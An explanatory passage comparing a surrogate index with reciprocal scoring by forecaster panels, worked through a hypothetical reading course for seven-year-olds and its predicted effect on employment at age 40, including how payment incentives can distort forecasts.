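Suppose officials want to know how much a new reading course for seven-year-olds will raise employment at age 40. A trial finds that the course raises reading scores by 8 points. In records of people born decades ago, each extra point at age seven is associated with an employment rate 0.5 percentage points higher at 40. The surrogate index therefore predicts an increase of 8 × 0.5 = 4 percentage points.

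The officials also use reciprocal scoring with two panels of forecasters. The forecasters notice that half the gain came from test questions much like the course exercises, so they count only 4 of the 8 points as better reading. They also think reading skill will matter less for getting a job than it used to, so they lower the multiplier from 0.5 to 0.3. Since they expect the other panel to reason the same way, both panels report 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 percentage points.

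The forecasters reject surrogacy when they discount the familiar questions, because a child who has practised for the test will do less well later than another child with the same score. They also reject comparability when they replace 0.5 with 0.3. If they are right on both points, their figure is better than the index's.

The panels might also disagree with the index only because each forecaster is paid to match the other panel. Suppose a popular book claims that reading courses have no lasting effect, and a forecaster expects the other panel to believe it. She thinks the real figure is 4. If her payment is 100 minus the squared distance from the other panel's median, she expects to earn 84 by reporting 4 and 100 by reporting 0. Or the forecasters might all report the index's figure of 4 because they expect everyone else to copy it. The two methods would then agree, but the panels would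 have added no evidence. The officials can make this copying less likely by collecting the forecasts before they publish the index.

It will take 33 years to find out who was right about employment, but only nine to see the children's exam results at 16. If the officials also ask for forecasts of those results, and build a second index from the old records to predict them, they can check both methods against the actual results while the children are still at school. The more accurate method would deserve more trust, although the course's effect could still fade or grow in the remaining 24 years.
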